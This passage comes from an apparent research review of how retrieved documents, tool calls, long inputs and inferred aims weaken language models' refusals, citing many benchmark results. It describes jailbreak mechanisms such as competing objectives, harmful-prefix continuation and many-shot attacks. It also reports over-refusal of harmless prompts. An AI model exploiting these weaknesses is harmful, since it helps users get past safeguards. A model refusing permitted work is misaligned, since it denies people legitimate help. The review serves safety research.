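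The extra effect of fetching was statistically significant in five of the eight models. Labelling pasted text as tool output did not remove the difference in most models. However, the models that could fetch were also given extra instructions to call the tool first and be direct, which might have contributed to the difference. Llama's figures are hard to interpret because 47% of its final outputs in the fetching condition were further tool calls instead of answers.

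The last row of the table avoids the problem of different instructions, because the model had the same tool and the same instructions. The user asked only for the page in the first turn and made the harmful request in the second, after the model had fetched it. Harm fell in seven of the eight models, by 0.22 points on average. Nawal and colleagues conclude that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page, which they call commitment bias.

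In a test of six models using enabling pages, separating the fetch from the harmful request lowered harm by 0.29 points. Adding a harmless greeting before the usual combined request lowered it by only 0.10, so the extra turn explains at most part of the benefit. Putting one unrelated question between the two steps helped slightly, and putting two there helped hardly any more. Separation also raised average accuracy on 94 trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0% across seven models, so it did not make the models less useful.

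These checks leave open at least one explanation, the order of the text. When a model fetches a page in response to a harmful request, the page comes between the request and the answer. In the other two conditions with a page, the request comes last. Those two conditions have almost identical scores (2.47 and 2.44), as one would expect if order were the cause. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* provides some evidence for this, reporting that models refused more often when the original request and image were repeated just before the final answer.

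The same paper has the most direct test of whether using a tool matters when the tool adds nothing. Models could zoom in on an image, but in one condition the tool returned the original. They failed to refuse 34.2% of harmful requests with this fake zoom and 34.0% with the real one. This is compatible with the finding that off-topic pages do no harm, because an unchanged image is still about the subject of the request.

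Tools can weaken refusal even when there are no documents. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models harmful tasks from a benchmark for agents. By my calculation from their results,

 the average refusal rate was 92% in ordinary conversation and 94% when the system prompt described the model as an agent but gave it no tools. It fell to between 69% and 77% when tools were available and the model was told to reply in plain text, and to 53% when the instruction was to use a tool. Llama-3.1-8B went from 94% to 10%.

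The way of counting refusals also changed once tools were available, from judging the text to checking whether the model made the relevant tool call. These two methods can give different results. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues found that models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the fetches they made for harmful requests. Models can also give harmful answers without fetching anything. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to 64.5% of those for which it made no fetch.

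### Commercial models

Nawal and colleagues repeated the test with opposing pages on six closed models, and the average harm score rose in all six. It rose by 0.07 points for both o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three models with the smallest increases had average scores of only 1.00 to 1.37 without a page.

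These totals exclude requests to reproduce copyrighted text, on which four of the six models moved 1.75 to 3.38 points in the opposite direction. Nawal and colleagues argue that the opposing pages for these requests are not really on topic because they discuss copyright enforcement rather than the work itself. That is plausible, but the averages for the open models include copyright requests. Including them for the closed models too would probably make the overall change negative for those four.

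Separating the fetch from the request reduced harm by 0.04 to 0.31 points in five of the six closed models. It increased harm by 0.37 points in DeepSeek-V3, so operators can't assume that it helps every model.

Newer models can still give harmful answers after fetching a page that helps with a harmful request. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) report in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* that Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed to fetch such a page for 21.3% of harmful requests in English, and that 44.4% of its answers after fetching were harmful. The figures were 46.3% and 46.7% for GPT-4.1, and 34.1% and 77.2% for the open model Gemma-4-31B. Without a comparison in which the models had no page, these figures do not show how much of the harm the page caused. A model that agrees to fetch the page has presumably already failed to treat the request as one it should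 refuse.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two main studies appear to reach different conclusions about harmless pages on the relevant topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase in harm in one of five models, while Nawal and colleagues found an increase on average and in seven of eight models.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of models. Both studies tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and they largely agree that, of the three, only Qwen clearly became more harmful. Four of Nawal and colleagues' eight models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. With opposing pages, the average increase in their table is 0.70 points for these four and 0.20 for the others. Neither study explains why Qwen is more susceptible, though Indira Saravanan and Fraser suspect its training.

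The instructions also differed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told models to answer only from the documents, which discourages a model from adding harmful details from memory. Nawal and colleagues asked for an answer based on the page but did not rule out other knowledge. If on-topic pages do harm by activating what a model already knows, the stricter instruction should hide some of the effect. Nawal and colleagues also had the models fetch the opposing pages, which they found makes answers somewhat more harmful than pasting the text.

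The scoring method could also affect the results. On the five-point scale, a flat refusal scores 1, and a reply that gives a warning and some general information scores 2. A model that repeats a page's warnings instead of refusing would therefore raise the average, even if a guard model would not flag its reply. The increase with opposing pages probably includes some replies of this kind, but it also includes serious failures such as the false encyclopedia passage.

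Finally, the studies used different kinds of pages. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept only on-topic articles that did not contain the answer. Nawal and colleagues sorted pages by stance, and their annotators noticed that some pages with a defensive framing still included operational detail. Some of the harm from pages that argue against a behaviour may therefore come from their content after all.

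## Does a long input by itself make a model less safe?

A long input makes some models less safe, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than the largest published drops suggest. In tests from 2025, Llama-3.1 models became less safe as the input grew, while GPT-4o's safety depended mainly on the topic of the text. In a 2026 test, most of fifteen models still did not carry out openly harmful requests surrounded by 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. Very long inputs also make some models worse at every task, including harmful ones, so a model may give fewer harmful answers only because it has become less capable.

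In 2024, Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that can succeed more often as the number of examples in the input grows.

### Sixteen models with and without a document

The main comparison is *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, February 2025), which tested sixteen models on 1,543 harmful instructions, each paired with web text averaging 5,424 words. (Another group has used the same name for a set of training data.) Paid workers collected documents on subjects such as fraud, mental illness and political conflict, and wrote three instructions for each document meant to draw out an unsafe reply. The benchmark kept the instruction most likely to succeed. One case pairs a study of gender differences in psychiatric research with an instruction to summarise the reasons for excluding women from research.

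Each model received the instruction alone, then with the document after it, then with the document before it. Three copies of GPT-4o mini judged the replies automatically. One listed the risks in the instruction, one summarised the document, and the third used the list and the summary to label the reply safe or unsafe. These labels matched human labels on 92% of 500 test replies.

The next table shows the percentage of cases scored safe for nine of the sixteen models. The last column is a calculation explained below.

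| Model | No document | With document | Expected from the scoring rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 37.1 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 58.7 |
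| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |

All sixteen models scored lower on safety with the document than without it. Llama-3.1-8B fell from second safest of the eight open models to second least safe. With documents, the models were safest when answering questions (46.3% safe on average) and scored below 30% on generating text, brainstorming, summarising and rewriting.

Some of the cases are easier to pass without a document simply because the model can't follow the instruction without one. For example, one instruction is to rewrite an article to claim that all wars are just. If a model with no article asks for the missing text, its reply is presumably safe. Rewriting and summarising account for 361 of the 1,543 cases, although many of those instructions also make sense without the document.

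### Two chances to fail

The two scores are also calculated differently. Without a document, a case counts as safe if the model's single reply is safe. With a document, the model replies twice, once for each position of the instruction, and both replies must be safe. A model could therefore score lower with documents even if they had no effect on its behavior.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that a document makes no difference and that the two replies are independent. If a model is safe with probability s without a document, both replies are safe with probability s². For the three models whose drops differ most clearly, that gives

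- Llama-3.1-8B: 0.742² = 55.1%, against a measured 13.4%
- GPT-4o: 0.737² = 54.3%, against 40.4%
- Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.899² = 80.8%, against 77.7%

On these assumptions, the rule would account for 9.1 points of Haiku's 12.2-point drop, 19.4 of GPT-4o's 33.3, 19.1 of Llama's 60.8 and all of Mixtral's. The average score across the sixteen models falls from 69.6% to 35.2%. The rule alone would lower it to 50.6%, accounting for a little over half of the drop.

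This is an illustration, not a corrected result. Two replies to the same instruction are probably not independent, because a model that refuses an instruction in one position is likely to refuse it in the other. The more the replies agree, the less the rule lowers the score, and the more of the drop must come from the document.

Even without assuming that Llama-3.1-8B's two replies are independent, we can conclude that adding a document raised its unsafe rate by at least 17.5 points on average, if the judge's labels are right. At least one of the two replies was unsafe in 86.6% of cases, so the unsafe rates for the two positions must add up to at least 86.6%, and their average must be at least 43.3%. Without a document, the rate was 25.8%. The same calculation gives a minimum increase of 3.5 points for GPT-4o and about 1 point for Haiku, which is small enough to be noise. The true increases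 may be much larger, but finding out would take separate scores for the two positions.

### Length or topic?

The documents in this benchmark are on the same subject as the instruction, and in some models a related document weakens refusal even when it is short. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested 400 cases with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama-3.1 models. They replaced the document with random words or with a document about a different safety issue, and kept the length the same.

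All four models were least safe with the relevant document, and random words affected safety about as much as unrelated documents did. The document's relevance mattered much more for the two GPT-4o models than for the two Llama models. The Llama models' safety changed relatively little among the three kinds of long text, so most of their drop seems to come from adding any long text. Random articles made models safer in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, but those models had instructions to answer only from the documents.

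In another test, Lu and colleagues varied the length directly. They took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words, ranked the paragraphs by relevance, and built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. Relevance is unlikely to explain the decline, since each longer version added less relevant paragraphs. The GPT-4o models' safety dropped sharply between no text and about 500 words, then hardly changed. If this test used the same two-reply rule, part of that first drop may again come from the scoring, but this would not affect the comparison between longer versions.

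Lu and colleagues also looked at individual replies. When given a document, GPT-4o mini listed methods of cyberattack and Llama-3.1-8B gave tips for writing fake news. Neither document contained this material, and each model had refused the same instruction without a document. This fits Nawal and colleagues' suggestion that a page on the relevant subject activates what the model already knows.

The position of a harmful instruction may affect safety, but the evidence is two selected examples, which cannot show how often this happens. In these examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B gave unsafe replies when the instruction came before the document and safe ones when it came after. Lu and colleagues suggest that the long text distracts the model from an instruction thousands of tokens back. If this pattern holds generally, the handbook assistant has the safer arrangement, because its software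 places the employee's question after the documents.

The models could still recognise many of these requests as harmful when a prompt reminded them to. Lu and colleagues tested two published safety prompts, and even under the strict rule, the stronger one raised the score with documents from 40.4% to 95.2% for GPT-4o and from 13.4% to 84.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are much larger than those Yu and colleagues found for search agents. The benchmark contains only harmful instructions, so it cannot be used to measure how much over-refusal the prompts caused.

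### Openly harmful requests in 64,000 tokens of unrelated text

A year later, newer models gave mostly safe replies in a simpler test. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 openly harmful requests inside text from unrelated books. Across fifteen models, an average of 100% of replies were safe with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it, and 95% with 64,000.

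Much of this small decline comes from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 72% and then to 55%. Without it, the average at 64,000 tokens is about 97%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored 100% at that length. Length alone had little effect on most of these models, but the result for Gemini 3 Flash shows that recent models can still be affected.

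The test was easy in two ways. The requests came from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of openly harmful requests that developers have had years to train against. A reply also counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the maximum harm score of 5, so a partly helpful answer would have counted as safe. The models did much worse when they had to infer the harmful aim from the text.

### Agents with padded inputs

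Results for agents are less consistent. In *When Refusals Fail* (December 2025), Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues gave four agents harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that simulates tools such as web search and social media accounts. They used the version of each task with the most detailed instructions, so that the tasks would be easy without padding. They then padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, on-topic articles or other tasks.

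The next table shows the results for random text placed after the task. The harmless-task score measures how much of the task the agent completed.

| Agent | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% (final figure unclear) | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | fairly steady, then rose near its context limit | fell by 10 points |
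| GPT-5 | very high throughout, up to 150,000 tokens | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell sharply, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives two figures. According to the abstract, the rate dropped to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but according to the results section, it halved, which would leave about 40%.

The advertised context window predicted performance poorly. Grok 4 Fast accepts 2 million tokens, but its score on harmless tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks fell faster when the padding came after the task than before it. An instruction far back in the input therefore seems harder to carry out, regardless of how its position affects refusals.

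Some of these refusal rates may be inaccurate. Hadeliya and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that was also one of the agents tested, to detect refusals by three of the agents. It missed refusals in which GPT-5 offered a harmless alternative, so they used GPT-4o with a stricter prompt to judge GPT-5. They also accessed the models through commercial services, which may apply their own safety filters.

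### When a less capable model looks safer

As with Gemma's weak reading in An and colleagues' tests, an agent can avoid doing harm simply because it cannot complete the task. If r is the share of harmful tasks it refuses and a is how well it completes the ones it attempts, the harm it does is roughly

h = (1 − r) × a

The scores on harmless tasks give an estimate of a. For GPT-4.1-nano, h is about 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and about 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with 200,000 tokens of padding. This threefold reduction matches the one Hadeliya and colleagues measured on harmful tasks. Even if the agent had refused at the same rate as without padding, h would have halved to 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so much of the apparent gain in safety comes from lost ability. The formula is approximate because an agent may be better at harmless tasks than harmful ones, and the benchmark gives partial credit for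 steps taken before a refusal.

Grok 4 Fast is the more worrying case. At 200,000 tokens, it completes almost no harmless tasks, so it should complete almost no harmful ones either, whether it refuses 40% of them or 10%. A test that counted only completed harm would make it look very safe at the length where it refuses least. If a later version kept its abilities at that length but not its refusals, it would complete harmful tasks.

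The same check can also support a good safety score. In Fu and colleagues' test, the open model GPT-oss-20b scored 99% safe at 64,000 tokens. Its accuracy on harmless requests placed in the text in the same way fell from 95% with no added text to 75% at that length, so it may have overlooked some of the harmful requests too. But even if it found only 75 of every 100 harmful requests, it fully answered just one, which makes its unsafe rate about 1.3% instead of 1%, so the drop in accuracy hides very little unsafe behavior.

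Refusals can also rise for reasons other than better recognition of harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals on very long inputs, and Grok 4 Fast refused some harmless tasks too. *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) reports a similar effect for questions that rest on a false premise, where the right response is to correct the mistake. The share of these questions that Claude Haiku declined to answer rose from zero at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5's share reached 78.8% at 512,000. The models did not accept the false premise more often. When someone asks the handbook assistant an ordinary question that contains a mistake, declining to answer makes the assistant less useful but no safer.

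Some agents in Hadeliya and colleagues' tests refused only after they had used a tool. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but long inputs made them relatively more common, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for private information and then declines to publish it counts as having refused, even though it has done part of the task.

### Finding harmful sentences among harmless ones

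One possible reason for weaker refusals is that models notice harmful material less reliably in a long text. In October 2025, Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested this with Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They mixed hateful, offensive or toxic sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments with harmless ones, numbered them, and asked each model to list the numbers of the harmful ones.

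When given one sentence at a time, the models missed few harmful sentences but flagged many harmless ones. Llama-3-8B found 89% of the hateful sentences, but it labelled 71% of all sentences hateful when only 38% were. In longer lists, the models estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well but often picked the wrong ones.

The most relevant experiment kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Both recall (the share of harmful sentences the model finds) and precision (the share of its picks that are harmful) fell. Precision would fall even if the model judged each sentence exactly as before, because more harmless sentences mean more chances for a false alarm. Recall would not, so its fall is better evidence that long inputs make harmful sentences harder to find.

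Models also found openly harmful sentences more reliably than ones that only implied harm. In lists of about 1,500 tokens where a quarter of the sentences were harmful, Llama-3-8B did best when those sentences were at the beginning and worst when they were at the end. In Lu and colleagues' examples, an instruction was more dangerous at the beginning. The two findings are compatible because finding a sentence in a list and refusing an instruction are different tasks, and a model might do one well and the other badly.

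The experiment supports only part of the explanation. The main tests used inputs of at most about 6,000 tokens, and a small model asked to list the numbers of the harmful sentences may lose track of the numbering even when it recognises those sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser did not test whether the models would refuse a harmful request. Their results matter most for systems that rely on a model to screen long documents, which usually contain a single harmful passage among many harmless ones.

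### What developers report for current models

Two leading developers' system cards from September 2026 contain little evidence on whether a long input by itself makes a model less safe. Anthropic tests Claude Fable 5.1 with single messages and with conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers towards harm. Its card lists long context under capability tests but reports no refusal rates for harmful requests that come with a long document.

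OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers more situations like those above, including conversations in which harmful intent becomes clear only from several messages together, and tasks in which the model can act through connected services. OpenAI reports that Astra handles both more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and resists jailbreaks better over longer interactions. The card's safety and robustness results do not include refusal rates by input length, or for the same request with and without documents. Some of these conversations may well be long, but an average over all of them could improve while the model remained less safe on the longest ones.

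## Why does safety training on short chats carry over poorly?

Safety training on short chats probably carries over poorly for several reasons. Its examples rarely look like document tasks, and it mostly changes the first words of a reply, so it has little effect once a model has begun to answer from a document. Many models also miss harmful aims that they have to infer. There is less evidence that related text draws out harmful knowledge, that long inputs draw attention away from the request, or that long conversations move a model out of its usual character. Most of the experiments used short prompts or deliberate attacks, so applying their results to something like the handbook assistant is a further inference.

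### Unfamiliar tasks and competing goals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways safety training can fail in *Jailbroken*. The first is mismatched generalisation, in which a model has abilities that its safety training never covered. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is much broader than safety training, so the model may be able to carry out an unusual request without having learned to refuse it. The second is competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some inputs make safety conflict with the other two goals.

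Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Inputs designed to exploit the two failures succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' safety tests. GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers when the researchers neutralised or reversed the instruction meant to create a conflict, which is good evidence for competing objectives, at least in models from 2023.

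An and colleagues suspect that both failures occur in RAG. The model has to synthesise information from relevant documents, a task that safety training rarely pairs with a refusal, and it may put being helpful first. If documents cause unsafe answers by getting around safety training, they should make little difference to a model that has hardly any. Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned Mistral model without the original's safety training, gave unsafe answers to 38.5% of questions without documents and 36.7% with safe documents. Adding safe documents raised Mistral-7B v0.3's rate from 20.5% to 35.0%, almost to Zephyr's level. Zephyr's rate could still have risen, since it reached 76.9% with unsafe documents. These results fit the explanation, but Zephyr is only one model.

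Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

But an unfamiliar format can't be the whole cause. Random articles made models safer in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, and off-topic pages did no harm in Nawal and colleagues' tests, although both are as unlike a short chat as relevant documents are. Competing objectives can account for this, because an irrelevant document gives the model nothing to be helpful with. Competing objectives also fit the large gains from safety prompts in the LongSafety tests, since a reminder can shift the balance between two goals but can't supply an ability the model lacks.

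Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem, because a larger model would still have conflicting training goals and might gain abilities that safety training does not cover. Yu and colleagues' later results for different sizes of Gemma 3 are more encouraging, although even the largest version refused less often with retrieval than without it.

Two papers extend the idea of mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites the success of unfamiliar kinds of attack as support for the idea, though the attacks could have succeeded for other reasons. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) considers systems that convert a long text into a compact internal representation before the model reads it. The component that converts the text learns to preserve meaning, but its training doesn't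 penalise losing the features that trigger a refusal. The paper proposes that the model therefore understands a harmful request but does not refuse it.

### Refusals that depend on the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, which they called shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

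They then made the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training, start each reply with a refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Even a model without safety training tends to finish a refusal once it has started one, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing how replies begin.

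To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared trained and base models word by word on harmful answers. Their measure was the KL divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the probability that the trained model gives to w as the next word, q(w) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the models agree. It was much higher for the first few words than for later ones. The reverse of the refusal experiment also worked: once a reply had begun as a harmful answer, the trained models continued it more than half the time.

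*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) offers a reason based on how much training changes each word of a refusal. When a model trains on an example refusal, the push on each word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. The push is therefore 99 times as large when p is 0.01 as when p is 0.99. The opening of a refusal is unlikely in a base model, so training changes it a lot, but the rest follows predictably from the opening, so training hardly changes it.

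Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for two common training methods, assuming that the probability of each later word gets arbitrarily close to 1. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability rose sharply after the first words but levelled off at around 0.5, well short of that assumption. At exactly 0.5, the push would still be half its maximum. The average may include many words that the model predicts almost perfectly, but the theorem describes a tendency in these models and does not fully explain it.

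Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which changing the training changed the result. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and the models often became more robust. Lyu and colleagues found that this kind of training helped Llama-2-7B-Chat much less when the harmful text appeared later in the reply. Training the model to recover at any point in the reply worked better, so protecting a longer opening is not enough.

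None of these experiments used retrieved documents, but a reply that reports what documents contain naturally opens with something other than a refusal. In Nawal and colleagues' tests on Qwen models, even a page arguing against a harmful request made the models much less likely to open with a refusal. If the later words of a reply offer little protection, a model that doesn't open with a refusal loses most of its safety on those requests.

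Shallow refusal seems avoidable in safety training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a different training order roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe text in three models. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of the reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A model that refuses only shallowly can also still contain internal signs that its reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that these signs become clearer as a harmful reply goes on. They appear mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much less at the words of the reply itself.

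### Harmful aims the model has to infer

In most of the retrieval tests so far, the user stated the harmful request openly. In February 2026, Fu and colleagues also tested what happens when the request is not stated. They gave fifteen models the same 100 harmful aims in two forms. The text either contained the request outright or gave information from which the model had to infer the aim. The second form had three versions, each requiring a different kind of inference. The final question was the same throughout.

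The table gives the percentage of safe replies for seven of the models and the average for all fifteen. The figures for inferred aims are averages over the three versions.

| Model | Stated aim, 64,000 tokens of added text | Inferred aim, no added text | Inferred aim, 64,000 tokens of added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
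| GPT-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Average of fifteen | 95 | 55 | 42 |

With no added text, every model gave only safe replies when the aim was stated. Having to infer the aim lowered the average share of safe replies by 45 points, and adding 64,000 tokens of unrelated text lowered it by another 13. When the aim had to be inferred, the added text made twelve models less safe but made Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly safer.

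Difficulty in working out the aim can't explain the unsafe replies, because a reply counted as unsafe only if it fulfilled the original aim, which a model could hardly do without working it out. If anything, confusion would make a model look safer. Fu and colleagues also tested harmless aims presented in the same way, and GPT-oss-20b worked out 95% to 100% of them at every length. At 64,000 tokens, only 40% to 53% of its replies to harmful aims were safe.

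GPT-oss-120b replied safely more often when it reasoned more. With 64,000 tokens of added text, 12% of its replies were safe at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Fu and colleagues also read the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b on 900 cases with 16,000 tokens of added text. At low effort, the model failed to detect the harm in 72.7% of cases, and in another 20.3% it gave a warning but complied anyway. At high effort, those figures were 13.0% and 10.0%. This suggests that extra reasoning works by helping the model detect harm, but Fu and colleagues note that the analysis is only observational. More effort may also change how a model corrects itself or applies its rules.

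Extra safety training made replies safer but also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. SafePath and STAR-1, two safety-trained versions of the small reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave safe replies 100% of the time when the aim was stated, up from 72% for the original model. When the aim had to be inferred, the original scored 34.2%, SafePath 82.3% and STAR-1 55.0%. But over-refusal on a separate set of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% for SafePath and 36.4% for STAR-1, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more of everything.

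Fu and colleagues found the contrast between stated and inferred aims by experiment, changing the form of the request while keeping its aim the same. The contrast applies to cases where the harm appears only when the model combines several pieces of text. It does not explain An and colleagues' findings, because their users stated the harmful request openly both with and without documents.

### Noticing harm and complying anyway

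A model can also detect harm and still not refuse. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied open reasoning models with short prompts. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would refuse. In several models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better records showed little or no drop.

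The probe may have learned to detect harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusals all came from a set of harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary chats. Yin and colleagues' intervention is more convincing. They looked for attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that made refusal less likely. Disabling 3% of them brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. Disabling heads can damage other abilities, as they acknowledge, so the result is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical repair.

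Cutting the reasoning short also made these models refuse more often, whereas more reasoning helped in Fu and colleagues' tests. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Yin and colleagues' main tests included direct harmful requests, whose aim is obvious, while Fu and colleagues' models had to reason to discover the aim.

### Knowledge that related text may bring out

Both An and colleagues and Nawal and colleagues suggest that a related document prompts a model to recall harmful details from its training. If so, a page's topic should matter more than its stance, and Nawal and colleagues' results largely support this.

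The experiment with edited pages shows that words about the subject make the model less likely to refuse. The evidence that the page activates stored knowledge is much weaker, because the page could produce the observed similarities in vocabulary just by making the model willing to answer.

Zephyr did not give more unsafe answers when it had safe documents, which is evidence against the stronger version of this idea, that such documents help models recall harmful details regardless of their safety training. An and colleagues also found almost the same rate of unsafe answers whether they allowed models to use their own knowledge or told them to use only the documents. But models often ignored the restriction, so the comparison provides little evidence about recall. A more modest explanation fits the results better, that the related page weakens refusal and the model then fills in details it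 could already have supplied.

### Competition for attention

A model reads its input through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight when it produces the next one. In a simplified form, the weight on token i is

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

where s_i is a relevance score and the sum runs over all the tokens. The weights add up to 1, so every added token competes with the rest. If all the scores were equal, a 50-token request would get 5% of the attention in an input of 1,000 tokens and less than 0.1% in one of 64,000. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and a high enough score can keep a request prominent, but a harmful passage or an earlier safety instruction could still lose influence as the input grows.

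If this explanation is right, unrelated text should weaken refusal, and longer text should weaken it more. In the tests of long inputs, Llama-3.1 models and Gemini 3 Flash behaved this way, but GPT-4o and most of the recent models did not keep getting less safe as the text grew. Fu and colleagues also found little sign that models overlook information in the middle of a long input.

Most of the more direct evidence does not concern whether chat models refuse. *LongGuard* (2026) measures this dilution in six guard models, but these are classifiers, and a classifier that misses a passage is different from a chat model that fails to refuse. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's own reasoning is to blame because it adds text that competes with the original input. Their "alignment loss rate" is the share of its accuracy that a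 model loses when irrelevant or distracting material surrounds a task. For Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics, it rose from 9.2% without reasoning to 33.1% with the most reasoning they allowed. This is a loss of mathematical accuracy and need not involve safety.

Wu and colleagues' refusal tests are more relevant. Qwen3-8B refused virtually all plainly harmful requests with or without reasoning, but under three existing attacks, reasoning lowered its refusal rate by 6 to 35 points. Reasoning can therefore make an attack more effective, but it changes much more than attention. Wu and colleagues also report that a method for re-emphasising the original input makes models more robust. This is closer to a causal test of attention's role, although emphasising the input might also help a model that had lost track of it for some other reason.

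### Drift from the assistant character

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer and character, and later training makes it behave by default as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether models move away from that character during conversations and become less safe as a result. They recorded the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while each played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. They then subtracted the average activity for the roles from the activity for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how much the model is acting as the default assistant.

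They then intervened on this position, in a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lower limit. The formula changes h only when the position is below the limit, adding just enough to bring it back. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The attacks asked the model to play a harmful character, so the experiment shows that character matters in those attacks, but not that a document causes the same kind of drift.

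The link between natural drift and harm is a correlation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues gave models a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The further a model was from its assistant character in the first turn, the more often it answered harmfully in the second (r = 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation). The type of character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

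Conversation length alone had little to do with how far models drifted from their usual character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to that character when helping with code or writing, but drifted when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted how close a model was to its usual character well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but predicted the change from the previous turn poorly (R² of 0.10). Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on a gradual build-up.

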